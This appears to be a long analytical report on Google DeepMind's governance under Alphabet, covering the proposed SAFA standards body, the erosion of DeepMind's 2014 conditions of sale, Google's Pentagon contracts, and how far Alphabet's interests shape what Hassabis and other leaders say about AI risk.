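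In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior administration officials had met almost daily in recent months to discuss possible guardrails. They could not agree on what to do, and Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

When Trump previewed his voluntary agreement with technology companies on 29 September, he told a reporter that "there should be tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, but did not make clear what they would be.

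Trump also set up a task force on superintelligence and gave it 120 days to do its work. In an interview for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, argued against fixed rules that new technology could soon make obsolete. Hassabis had the same worry, so he had proposed updating the tests every quarter. Kupor and other officials had more confidence in outside audits and direct reports to company boards, because a company that ignored these could face trouble under securities law. But securities law mainly protects investors, and would not by itself require a company to delay a dangerous model.

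One part of Hassabis's plan is nevertheless already in operation. According to Curi, the Commerce Department has carried out voluntary reviews of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The reviews come from Trump's June order, not from Hassabis's proposal, and the government runs them directly.

### What survives in SAFA

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a self-regulatory body, and credited the idea to Hassabis, who had by then given up running Google DeepMind. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

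The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming its chief executive, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Krishnan is a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Others under discussion for senior posts included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR. Some of these people had not yet been approached.

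The table compares Hassabis's proposal with the plans for SAFA that reporters described in September.

| Feature | Hassabis's Standards Body | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Government role | Federal oversight | None |
| Which models count as frontier | Benchmarks set by the body | Benchmarks set by the body |
| Tests before release | Carried out with federal agencies and national laboratories | Support for outside testers; the companies are still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself |
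| Force | Voluntary, then compulsory for the US market | Enforcement powers not set out |
| After release | Labs help to fix critical flaws | Rules for reporting safety and security incidents |
| Outside auditors | Encouraged | SAFA would set their qualifications |
| Open-weight models | Covered if they reach the frontier | Most not expected in the first round; covered later if they reach the threshold |
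| Slowdown | Could coordinate one | Not among the reported functions |

SAFA's plans keep much of the technical work the essay proposed, and in places are more specific. SAFA would turn the labs' voluntary promises into detailed standards. For example, if Google promises to test a model for dangerous abilities, SAFA could specify how thorough the tests must be and who is qualified to check them. Its rules for reporting incidents might also have helped after the July break-in.

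The plan no longer includes federal backing, so it has lost the only means Hassabis proposed for making a company comply. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes SAFA as based on FINRA, but like an ordinary trade association, SAFA has no equivalent of the SEC to enforce its rules. It could perhaps expel a member that broke them, which would embarrass the company but not stop it from selling its models.

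The lack of oversight would also make a slowdown harder to arrange. US competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, so three leading labs that agreed to hold back their models might have to defend the agreement in court. Government supervision would give them at least a partial defence against the charge that they are forming a cartel.

The companies do not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in SAFA's first round of evaluations. That should reassure those who feared Hassabis's plan would immediately burden open models, but it would also leave out, at least at first, the open models he had warned about. Some people in the industry still worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, because its founders would help decide which competitors need testing.

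It could also duplicate existing work. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have an industry group with similar aims, the Frontier Model Forum, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models. Some members of SAFA's working group think the centre lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models, and want to add to its tests. A person who had worked with the Forum was more sceptical, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation.

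By early December 2026 the three companies had not announced SAFA's launch. Their own deadline had not passed, but Hassabis had hoped for a federally overseen body before the end of the year, and that was almost certainly not going to happen. Trump's task force is due to finish in early 2027, around the time the companies hope to start. If the task force recommended that the government recognise SAFA's tests and require companies to pass them, SAFA could still become close to what Hassabis proposed.

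## What has Alphabet's ownership done to DeepMind's safety commitments?

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 on two conditions. A board that Google did not control would oversee any AGI, and nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google has dropped the second condition, and there is no public sign that the board ever made a decision. Google has since published other safety commitments, but it can change them on its own. Ownership explains only part of this, because rival labs made similar choices and Hassabis defended Google's most disputed one.

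| Year | Commitment | What became of it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | An ethics board controls any AGI | By 2021 a council of mostly Google executives was to oversee DeepMind's work | Anonymous sources in press reports |
| 2014 | No military use | Google sells AI to the US and Israeli militaries | A published interview in which Hassabis did not dispute it |
| 2016 | An outside panel reviews DeepMind's work on health | Google absorbed the health unit and dissolved the panel | Company statements and press reports |
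| 2018 | Google builds no AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Google removed the pledge in February 2025 | Google's own post |
| 2018 | DeepMind and Hassabis do not support lethal autonomous weapons | Google's 2026 Pentagon contract has no enforceable ban on them | A signed pledge; press reports of the contract |
| 2024 | Google is open about how it tests frontier models | The safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks after the model | Public documents |

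### The conditions of the sale

Hassabis did not need to sell DeepMind, which had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games, according to Hodson in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843. But Google could offer far more money and computing power, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating a deal that would give DeepMind both while keeping it a separate entity.

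Senior barristers in London drew up a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. One source told Hodson that DeepMind therefore had solid legal backing to keep its most dangerous technology out of Google's sole control. Another said that all three founders sat on the board. If so, the board was hardly independent of DeepMind, though it was independent of Google. Both sources spoke anonymously, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

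The evidence for the military condition is better. In April 2025 Perrigo reminded Hassabis that Google had signed a contract not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Hassabis explained why things had changed and did not dispute that the contract had existed. Sebastian Mallaby, whose 2026 book *The Infinity Machine* draws on conversations with Hassabis, also describes both conditions, according to TBPN Digest's (2026) summary of an interview with him. Mustafa Suleyman was the founder keenest to press Google for the board, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's work.

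### An early test in health care

DeepMind set up a health division in 2016 to build Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. The work required sensitive hospital records. Suleyman, who led the division, promised that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and appointed an outside panel to review the work.

In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news broke that DeepMind's health team would join it. Hospitals had three days' notice, according to documents from freedom of information requests that Hodson cites. DeepMind said the merger would combine efforts with more resources. It added that no contracts had yet moved to Google, that none would without the hospitals' consent, and that the change did not allow Google to use patient data in other products. Google's critics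 still considered the merger a broken promise.

After the change, Google dissolved the panel in 2019, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. The panel had no power to prevent this. People familiar with the event told Hodson that one member, Mike Bracken, had left in 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. Its chair, Julian Huppert, disagreed and pointed out that members could speak openly because they had no duty of confidentiality. This was an advantage over the Ethics Board, whose members the public could not name.

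### The bid for independence

DeepMind's founders also spent years asking Google for a new legal structure, and one of their suggestions was the kind a non-profit has. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the systems they hoped to build, according to people familiar with the plans who spoke to the Wall Street Journal's Parmy Olson. The Verge Today's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* recounts her report.

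Google ended the talks in the spring of 2021. It told DeepMind that the plan made no sense after so much investment. DeepMind had lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019, so the objection was fair from a shareholder's point of view, but it did not address the founders' argument, which was about power. DeepMind said publicly that it had "explored different structures" and still had "operational autonomy", without mentioning a refusal or a disagreement.

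Olson also reported that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. The Verge noticed that her report did not mention the Ethics Board. In theory the two bodies could have coexisted, with the council reviewing current projects and the board waiting for AGI, but that division would work only if AGI arrived all at once. If it emerges from a series of products, as Google now seems to expect, the people who review each product will have made most of the important decisions before the board's authority begins.

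### The merger

DeepMind's operational autonomy lasted two more years, until the merger with Google Brain. According to TechYes, Pichai was responding to both ChatGPT and a renewed threat from Microsoft in search. The *Book review* quotes Hassabis telling Mallaby in that period that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Mallaby concluded that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

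The merger removed the separate company that the 2014 terms had protected and made the same managers responsible for both safety and a flagship product, but it did not formally repeal any publicly known safety commitment. According to CCStartup (2026), Hassabis later said that the organisation had to be "scrappier" and "ship things really quickly", and that he spoke to Pichai every day.

However, before ChatGPT, Google had held back its own chatbots rather than push for speed. Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that the public proved far more tolerant of tools that make things up than Google had assumed. A large owner with a reputation to protect can slow a laboratory down, but Google's caution ended when a smaller rival showed that Google was losing customers by holding back.

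### The weapons pledge

Google made its public promise about weapons because its staff protested. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. It then published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

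DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean signed a separate pledge the same year to neither "participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. The former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner recalled the pledge in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026).

By 2024, DeepMind's staff had reason to doubt that the principles covered everything Google sold. In August, TIME reported that nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the lab, had signed a letter in May asking its leaders to end military contracts. They were particularly worried about Google's cloud contract with Israel. They wanted DeepMind to stop military users from accessing its technology and to set up a body to prevent such access in future. Google answered that the Israeli contract was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

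In February 2025 Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-authored the post announcing the new principles. Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026) quotes a reason given in the post, "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a more complex geopolitical landscape.

Two months later Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he replied. He said that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He added that capable open models were already available for anyone to use for anything. For specialised work, he said, Google planned to concentrate on areas where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and he thought it arguably had "a moral duty" to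 help there.

Hassabis also insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that he cannot truthfully say this after co-authoring the post that removed the weapons ban. Hassabis's statement is defensible only if the ban was one application of that principle. Even then the change was large, because employees and customers knew in advance from the ban what Google would refuse, whereas now Google judges each of its own deals, usually in private.

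The argument from geopolitics is stronger. Someone who opposed military AI in 2014 could reasonably have changed his mind after Russia invaded Ukraine. But that argument supports only some military work, and Google could have kept a narrower promise, such as one against weapons that fire without human approval.

### Publishing less, and later

Google became more guarded about its research in the same months. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former DeepMind scientists, that the lab had tightened its rules on publishing. Papers on generative AI that managers considered strategic faced a six-month delay, and researchers had to persuade more people before they could publish. Some of the scientists said it had become harder to release results that made Gemini look bad compared with its competitors. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to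 publishing and contributing to the wider research community.

The scientists spoke anonymously, and similar complaints predate the merger. In 2019, researchers told Hodson they had to battle through layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper. DeepMind's reason then was to avoid frightening the public about AGI, but by 2025 the reported reason was commercial.

Secrecy has mixed effects on Hassabis's two risks. A lab that withholds a powerful training method keeps it from people who would misuse it. But if a lab delays results about its own model's weaknesses, outsiders will be slower to discover how the model might fail. The public cannot tell which kind of paper Google is holding back.

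The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro is easier to check because the dates are public. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they tested frontier models. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. An AI governance expert, quoted in a Fortune headline, called the report "meager" and "worrisome". Google said that the model was still experimental and that it publishes such reports once a model is generally available. But the public could already use the model, so calling it experimental did not reduce the risk.

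That August, sixty British MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. A breach is hard to prove because the Seoul text set no deadline in days. But published tests are meant to let others judge a model before they rely on it, and a report that arrives three weeks late comes too late for that.

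Google has been quicker since, though not always. It released Gemini 3 Pro and published its framework report on the model in the same month, November 2025, and the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro also came out in the month of that model's release. Its autumn 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon was by far its most detailed. But the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon still had no model card at least a week after Google announced it.

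### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

Google's defence work grew quickly after it dropped the weapons pledge. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By March 2026 Gemini was available on unclassified systems to the Pentagon's workforce of three million, according to Intelligibberish.

Hassabis supported this. In January 2026 he told a staff meeting that the company was "leaning more" into defence and national security, and that he was "very comfortable" with its approach. Business Insider reported his remarks from a recording, according to Claw Times. Tom Lue, the lab's vice president of global affairs, assured staff that a "robust process" tested each partnership against Google's principles.

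Google next agreed to classified work for the Pentagon, which wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful purpose" as the limit on how it used their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, a decision Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI and xAI accepted similar terms, and Google signed in late April. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes Google's agreement and the reaction to it.

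Google's contract says that its AI "is not intended for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without proper human control, and that it should not be used for either. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. He thought OpenAI's contract had at least one guarantee on surveillance that Google's lacked, but warned that OpenAI had published less of its text and that other clauses might weaken that guarantee.

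"Lawful" is a looser limit than it sounds. American agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers, and an AI system could combine millions of such records into profiles of individual citizens. Several statutes restrict surveillance, but lawmakers wrote them before anyone could analyse purchased data so cheaply.

The terms matter for Hassabis's first risk, misuse, because states can misuse AI too. A military that used Gemini to choose targets without human oversight would be acting against Google's stated intention, which makes it misuse under DeepMind's research plan. But Google could neither veto that use nor keep its filters in place, so it would have given up two of the plan's main safeguards. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that Gemini was currently too large and slow to run on a drone, but he was more worried about the precedent for later models.

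### Why the staff lost this time

The best account of the internal opposition comes from Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the deal. He is a committed participant, and outsiders cannot check most of his private conversations, but the petition he organised also appeared in the New York Times. He began campaigning in January 2026 to end Google's cloud contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, after the department's officers shot two people dead. The campaign widened when the Pentagon pressured Anthropic.

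Turner thought that Google would ignore a hundred departing engineers but might listen to a few it could not easily replace, so he concentrated on Dean, then Google's chief scientist. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed a petition to Dean within a day or two. In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner asked Dean to use his influence against Google's own deal too, but doubts that he did.

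Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which experts in military and surveillance law had reviewed. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says that nobody acted on it and that, until Google signed, senior managers kept insisting it would not. The Pentagon might well have rejected his terms, as it had rejected Anthropic's. He complains that Google never made such a counteroffer, though he may not have seen everything its negotiators proposed.

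Close to 600 employees signed an open letter when news of the likely deal leaked, and the number later rose to about 1,000. They asked Google to "reject any classified workloads" and argued that Google could not otherwise guarantee that its AI would not be put to harmful uses, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in Britain, said managers encouraged staff to trust the leadership, "but it's all left very broad". Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military, but an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the memo did not explicitly mention the agreement.

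A protest had changed Google's policy in 2018, but this one was smaller, and Google had changed. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had made staff less secure in their jobs, and that Google had since shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network where people organised. Google also gave up only one contract in 2018, whereas refusing in 2026 might have led to the treatment Anthropic received, and OpenAI and xAI had already accepted.

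*Why I Left Google DeepMind* criticised Dean for staying. After Dean left on 5 August, Turner added a note welcoming the departure but acknowledging that no public information tied it to the Pentagon. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Dean did tell the New York Times that working outside a public company would let his team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Alphabet is nevertheless a founding investor in his new company.

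### How much of this is Alphabet's doing?

*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from July 2026, calls the Pentagon deal "a cautionary tale", since Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that something like it would not happen. Mallaby also thinks Hassabis has slipped on the military commitment. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward, according to TBPN Digest.

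Ownership clearly mattered in 2021, when Google refused to give up control, and in 2023, when it ended DeepMind's separate existence. Ownership explains less about the decisions that followed. OpenAI, which no larger company owns, also took military work and signed a similar contract. An independent DeepMind would have faced the same rivals with much less computing power, and might have had to find another rich partner. Anthropic's example shows that a lab could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but also how much it could lose by doing so.

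Hassabis's role is also easy to underrate. He co-authored the post that ended the weapons pledge, defended it to a journalist, and told his staff he was comfortable with defence work. This suggests that Alphabet did not simply overrule him, although an executive who privately disagreed might have said much the same.

DeepMind has also done safety work under Alphabet. It produced its Frontier Safety Framework, its plan for AGI safety and its tests for deception after the merger, and outsiders tested Gemini 4 Argon for misuse. Outsiders can compare the framework with what Google does, which they could not do with the secret 2014 agreement.

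But the 2014 agreement, if Hodson's sources described it correctly, gave somebody other than Google the power to refuse, which none of the newer commitments does. Google's internal bodies decide whether a model is safe enough, and Google can amend the framework at any time. That is the largest change in the record for a lab whose founders once argued that no single company should control AGI. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), an interview from September, Mallaby argues that the sooner governments regulate AI, the better.

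Hassabis also had influence that did not depend on any contract. Hodson observed in 2019 that many employees felt more loyal to him than to Google, and that Google needed to keep them from joining its competitors. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that when Hassabis gave up running the lab in August 2026, some employees wondered whether the company would eventually phase him out.

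## Do Alphabet's interests limit what DeepMind's leaders say in public?

Alphabet's interests probably do limit what DeepMind's leaders say in public, but mostly on subjects close to Google. DeepMind's founders were worried about AI before Google bought the company, and Hassabis still speaks freely about the general risk of an AI disaster, but he is much more guarded about Google's own releases. He has not put a number on the chance of catastrophe, and he does not appear to have endorsed any particular binding bill. There is no public evidence that Alphabet told him to hold back.

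There are three plausible explanations for what Hassabis says in public. He may mean what he says. He may be more worried or more critical than he says, but hold back because he works for a listed company. Or he may speak partly because it helps Google, which gains from looking responsible and from helping to write the rules.

If Hassabis's public statements reflect conviction, he should have held the same views before he had a large company to protect, and holding them should sometimes have put him at a disadvantage. If he is holding back, he should avoid some subjects, especially Google's products and legal risks, and people who leave the company should talk more freely than people who stay. If his motive is commercial, he should favour remedies that Google can easily adopt and avoid those that would burden it more than its rivals. All three explanations could be true at once.

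### What the founders said before the sale

Shane Legg left the clearest early record. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In 2011, when DeepMind was a year old, he answered questions about AI risk on the forum LessWrong. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance that badly built AI would wipe out humanity within a year or so of reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate.

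Hassabis wrote less about risk in those years, so the evidence about him comes mostly from later accounts. Maureen Dowd reported in Vanity Fair in 2017 that Elon Musk had once described Mars to Hassabis as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis answered that the AI would follow people there. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese commentary drawing on a biography and a documentary, says that Hassabis presented DeepMind to Musk as a new Manhattan Project with himself as its Oppenheimer. Musk, whose main concern was AI safety, invested $5 million.

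DeepMind was already including the danger of AI in its pitch to investors when it had no products to sell. Hassabis's early statements are therefore weaker evidence of pure conviction than they first appear. Legg's answers on LessWrong are harder to explain as salesmanship, because a possible 50% chance of extinction would worry most investors.

The terms of the 2014 sale are better evidence. In private negotiations, where looking responsible would have won them no public credit, Hassabis and his co-founders asked Google for an outside board and a ban on military use. They could presumably have asked for more money instead.

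### Which statements he signs

In May 2023, about a month after he began running the merged Google DeepMind, Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. TechYes listed Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the other signatories. Legg also signed, but Pichai did not. Hassabis's signature supports the explanation that he speaks from conviction, since a company that wanted its AI chief to sound reassuring would be unlikely to want him to sign a warning about extinction. But the statement did not require Google to do anything.

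The table covers this and other public appeals, along with two that Google joined as a company.

| Date | Text | What it asks for | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | A six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Not by Hassabis |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Making the risk of extinction a global priority | By Hassabis |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not by Hassabis |
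| July 2026 | Experts' letter on the economy | Action on AI's economic effects | Not by Hassabis |
| August 2026 | Industry letter on cyberattacks | Access to the best models for defenders, and public money for cyberdefence | By Google |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary safety measures | By Google |
| October 2026 | Scientists' letter on containment | An international body, containment standards and a register of incidents | Reportedly not by Hassabis |

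Except on weapons, Hassabis has not signed the appeals that would have required Google to stop or change something. He signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons and a 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, but Google had its own restrictions on such work when he signed each one.

However, most of the missing signatures have other explanations. The reasons Hassabis gave for rejecting the pause letter had nothing to do with Google, and Altman and Dario Amodei, who did not work for Alphabet, did not sign it either. Several DeepMind researchers did sign, so the company evidently did not forbid it. The heads of the other leading labs also did not sign the 2025 superintelligence statement. The pattern looks more like caution among people who run AI companies than a rule specific to Alphabet.

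The Express Tribune's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* (2026) reported the July 2026 letter's warning that AI could transform economies faster than the Industrial Revolution did. Hassabis published an essay the next day that made much the same comparison. The Decoder's *DeepMind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* noted that he had not signed the letter, even though his argument sounded similar. He may have preferred to make his case himself, or the organisers may never have asked him to sign.

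The October letter is the closest to Hassabis's own views. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the letter asked for advanced models to start out isolated from external networks, under independent oversight, and for an international body to set containment standards. The next day in Dublin, Hassabis proposed offline testing and supported an international body. But the signatories also wanted a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public, and they argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Google had signed voluntary commitments the month before, and a public register would presumably include Google's own failures.

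Hassabis probably did not sign the letter. InternetUA took the claim that he didn't from another Ukrainian outlet, which credited Reuters, but Reuters' story about the letter does not mention him. It names only the AI researcher Yann LeCun as a prominent absentee. LeCun has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, so he may have declined to sign because he disagreed with the letter. Hassabis seems to disagree with less of it than LeCun does, so disagreement alone is a weaker explanation for his absence.

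### What he leaves out

Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that the risk of catastrophe was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. He said he had no figure for the probability, because a figure would imply a precision that does not exist. That is a respectable reason, but he could give a range, as Legg did in 2011. He already gives a range for the arrival of AGI, whose date nobody can calculate either.

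Google does not seem to stop its staff from giving such numbers. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. But headlines would present a number from Hassabis as Google's rather than one person's opinion, so he may have less freedom to give one than the people who work under him.

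Criticism of a Google release is rarer still. British parliamentarians complained to Hassabis about the late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), but the published defence came from Google. He has acknowledged a fault that was already public. In February 2024, after Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, he told an audience in Barcelona that the feature had not worked as intended. Pichai was harsher and told staff that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable".

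Few executives criticise their own products, so this silence would be normal at any company. It matters more here because Hassabis asks governments to rely on people like him for warnings, and governments most need to hear early about failures inside the labs.

Hassabis does not appear to have publicly supported either of two California bills on AI safety, and this is a stronger sign that Alphabet's interests limit what he says. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some from DeepMind. Google objected to it, and the governor vetoed it. The second, SB 53, was a milder bill about transparency. Anthropic endorsed it in 2025, and it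 became law.

His stated views could explain this. He wants international or at least national rules that officials can revise quickly, so he may think a state law is the wrong tool. But Amodei also prefers national rules, and his company still endorsed SB 53. If Hassabis had thought SB 1047 was better than nothing, saying so would have contradicted or at least embarrassed his employer. Reluctance to do that explains his silence on the bill at least as well as his views on regulation do.

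### What Hinton could say after he left

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, resigned from Google in May 2023 after ten years there. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that Google had behaved very responsibly. By his account, nobody had silenced him, but he had felt obliged to be careful about what he said while he worked there.

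Hinton is the best evidence that working for Google can restrain what people say, because he has described holding back himself. The New York Times reported that he did not sign the pause letter partly because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies before resigning. But he also told CNN that he had not signed it because China would not stop if America did, and Hassabis gave almost the same reason. Someone who knew only that Hinton had not signed could have attributed it to loyalty or to conviction, and either explanation would have been partly right.

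Since leaving Google, Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 30 years. He has signed both the 2025 superintelligence statement and the October 2026 letter. He was 75 when he left and had no laboratory to run, so he had less to lose by speaking out than Hassabis would. His views had also changed shortly before he resigned, so he probably spoke more frankly partly because he had become more alarmed.

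In July 2025 Hinton said on the podcast *One Decision* that most people at the big companies were "downplaying the risk" in public. He singled out Hassabis as someone who really understood the risks and wanted to do something about them. This suggests that Hassabis speaks from conviction, since Hinton no longer had to protect Google and had known Hassabis for years. But Hinton was vouching for his former colleague's understanding and motives, and did not say that Hassabis tells the public everything he thinks.

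Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. His posts, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, prompted employees of several labs, including DeepMind, to speak out as well. Coxon insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt. If he is right, executives are understating their worries to the press, rather than exaggerating them as is usually suspected. He didn't name Hassabis, though, and had not worked at DeepMind.

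People can also speak out without leaving their companies. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, reported that executives as well as employees signed the July 2026 petition for a way to slow AI development. In September, scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic joined Hinton and Bengio in warning that automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, a runaway increase in AI's abilities, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. Because it has become normal for people inside these companies to sign alarming documents, signing is less risky and a missing signature is slightly more informative.

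### Pichai, Legg and Kavukcuoglu

Alphabet's leaders describe the danger of AI differently, which suggests that the company does not enforce a common line. Pichai, who has the strongest duty to shareholders, told Fridman in June 2025 that the underlying risk of AI causing human extinction was "actually pretty high", but he was optimistic because he expected people to cooperate as the danger became clearer. Hassabis used no wording as strong as "pretty high" when he answered Fridman a few weeks later.

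Legg has been at Google as long as Hassabis and is still willing to give numbers, at least on timing. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, much as he had predicted before the sale. He does not run a product, and journalists quote him less often, so being precise is probably less risky for him. His record suggests that joining Google did not change the founders' basic beliefs.

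Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, talks mostly about products. *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (Montti, 2026) describes an interview in which he explained how Gemini was moving from answering questions to completing tasks for users. Six weeks later in Dublin, Hassabis described the same independence as a source of danger. Both are right, but someone who heard only Kavukcuoglu would learn much less about the risk. When Alphabet divided the two roles in August, it also divided the message between two people, and Hassabis, who gives the warnings, no longer decides what to release.

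### Two accounts of self-improvement

Google's leaders have described AI's role in building new AI differently to different audiences. The safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration of AI research. Decrypt reported that Google attributed the model's unusually high score on Google's internal ability index to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published by the Financial Times on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He linked it to Google's stronger position among the leading labs (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*) and to faster Gemini launches (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

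Those launches were fast. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November, an average of one every 12 days after the first. Faisal explains that AI systems now help researchers design new models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find errors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process could run by itself, and promised that people would continue to oversee it.

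The two accounts can both be true, especially if research is getting harder and AI's help only keeps progress on its earlier trend. Several models released close together might also be variants of one large project, so the number of launches may be a poor measure of research speed.

But the difference fits Google's interests. A finding of substantial acceleration in the safety report would have triggered Google's own rules for a critical capability level. A claim in a financial newspaper that AI is helping to build better AI signals to investors and customers that Google is ahead. The company therefore had a reason to describe the effect as small in the report and large in the newspaper, even if everyone involved was being truthful.

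Hassabis complicates the comparison because he reportedly called recursive self-improvement frightening in November, the same month his successor credited it with Google's success. That is hard to reconcile with a company that makes its leaders all say the same thing. Google could clear up much of the confusion by publishing the same measurement of research speed for Gemini 4 Neon, the latest of the four, as it did for Argon.

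### What Google gains from the warnings

A reputation for safety has become valuable. The day after Hassabis published his essay, Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) described an industry facing "rising populist anger" whose other leaders were too controversial to speak for it. Critics portrayed Altman as a mercenary and accused Amodei of spreading fear. Hassabis, a Nobel laureate who talks about curing disease, was a more attractive representative. Alphabet benefits from his public standing, whether or not he intends it to.

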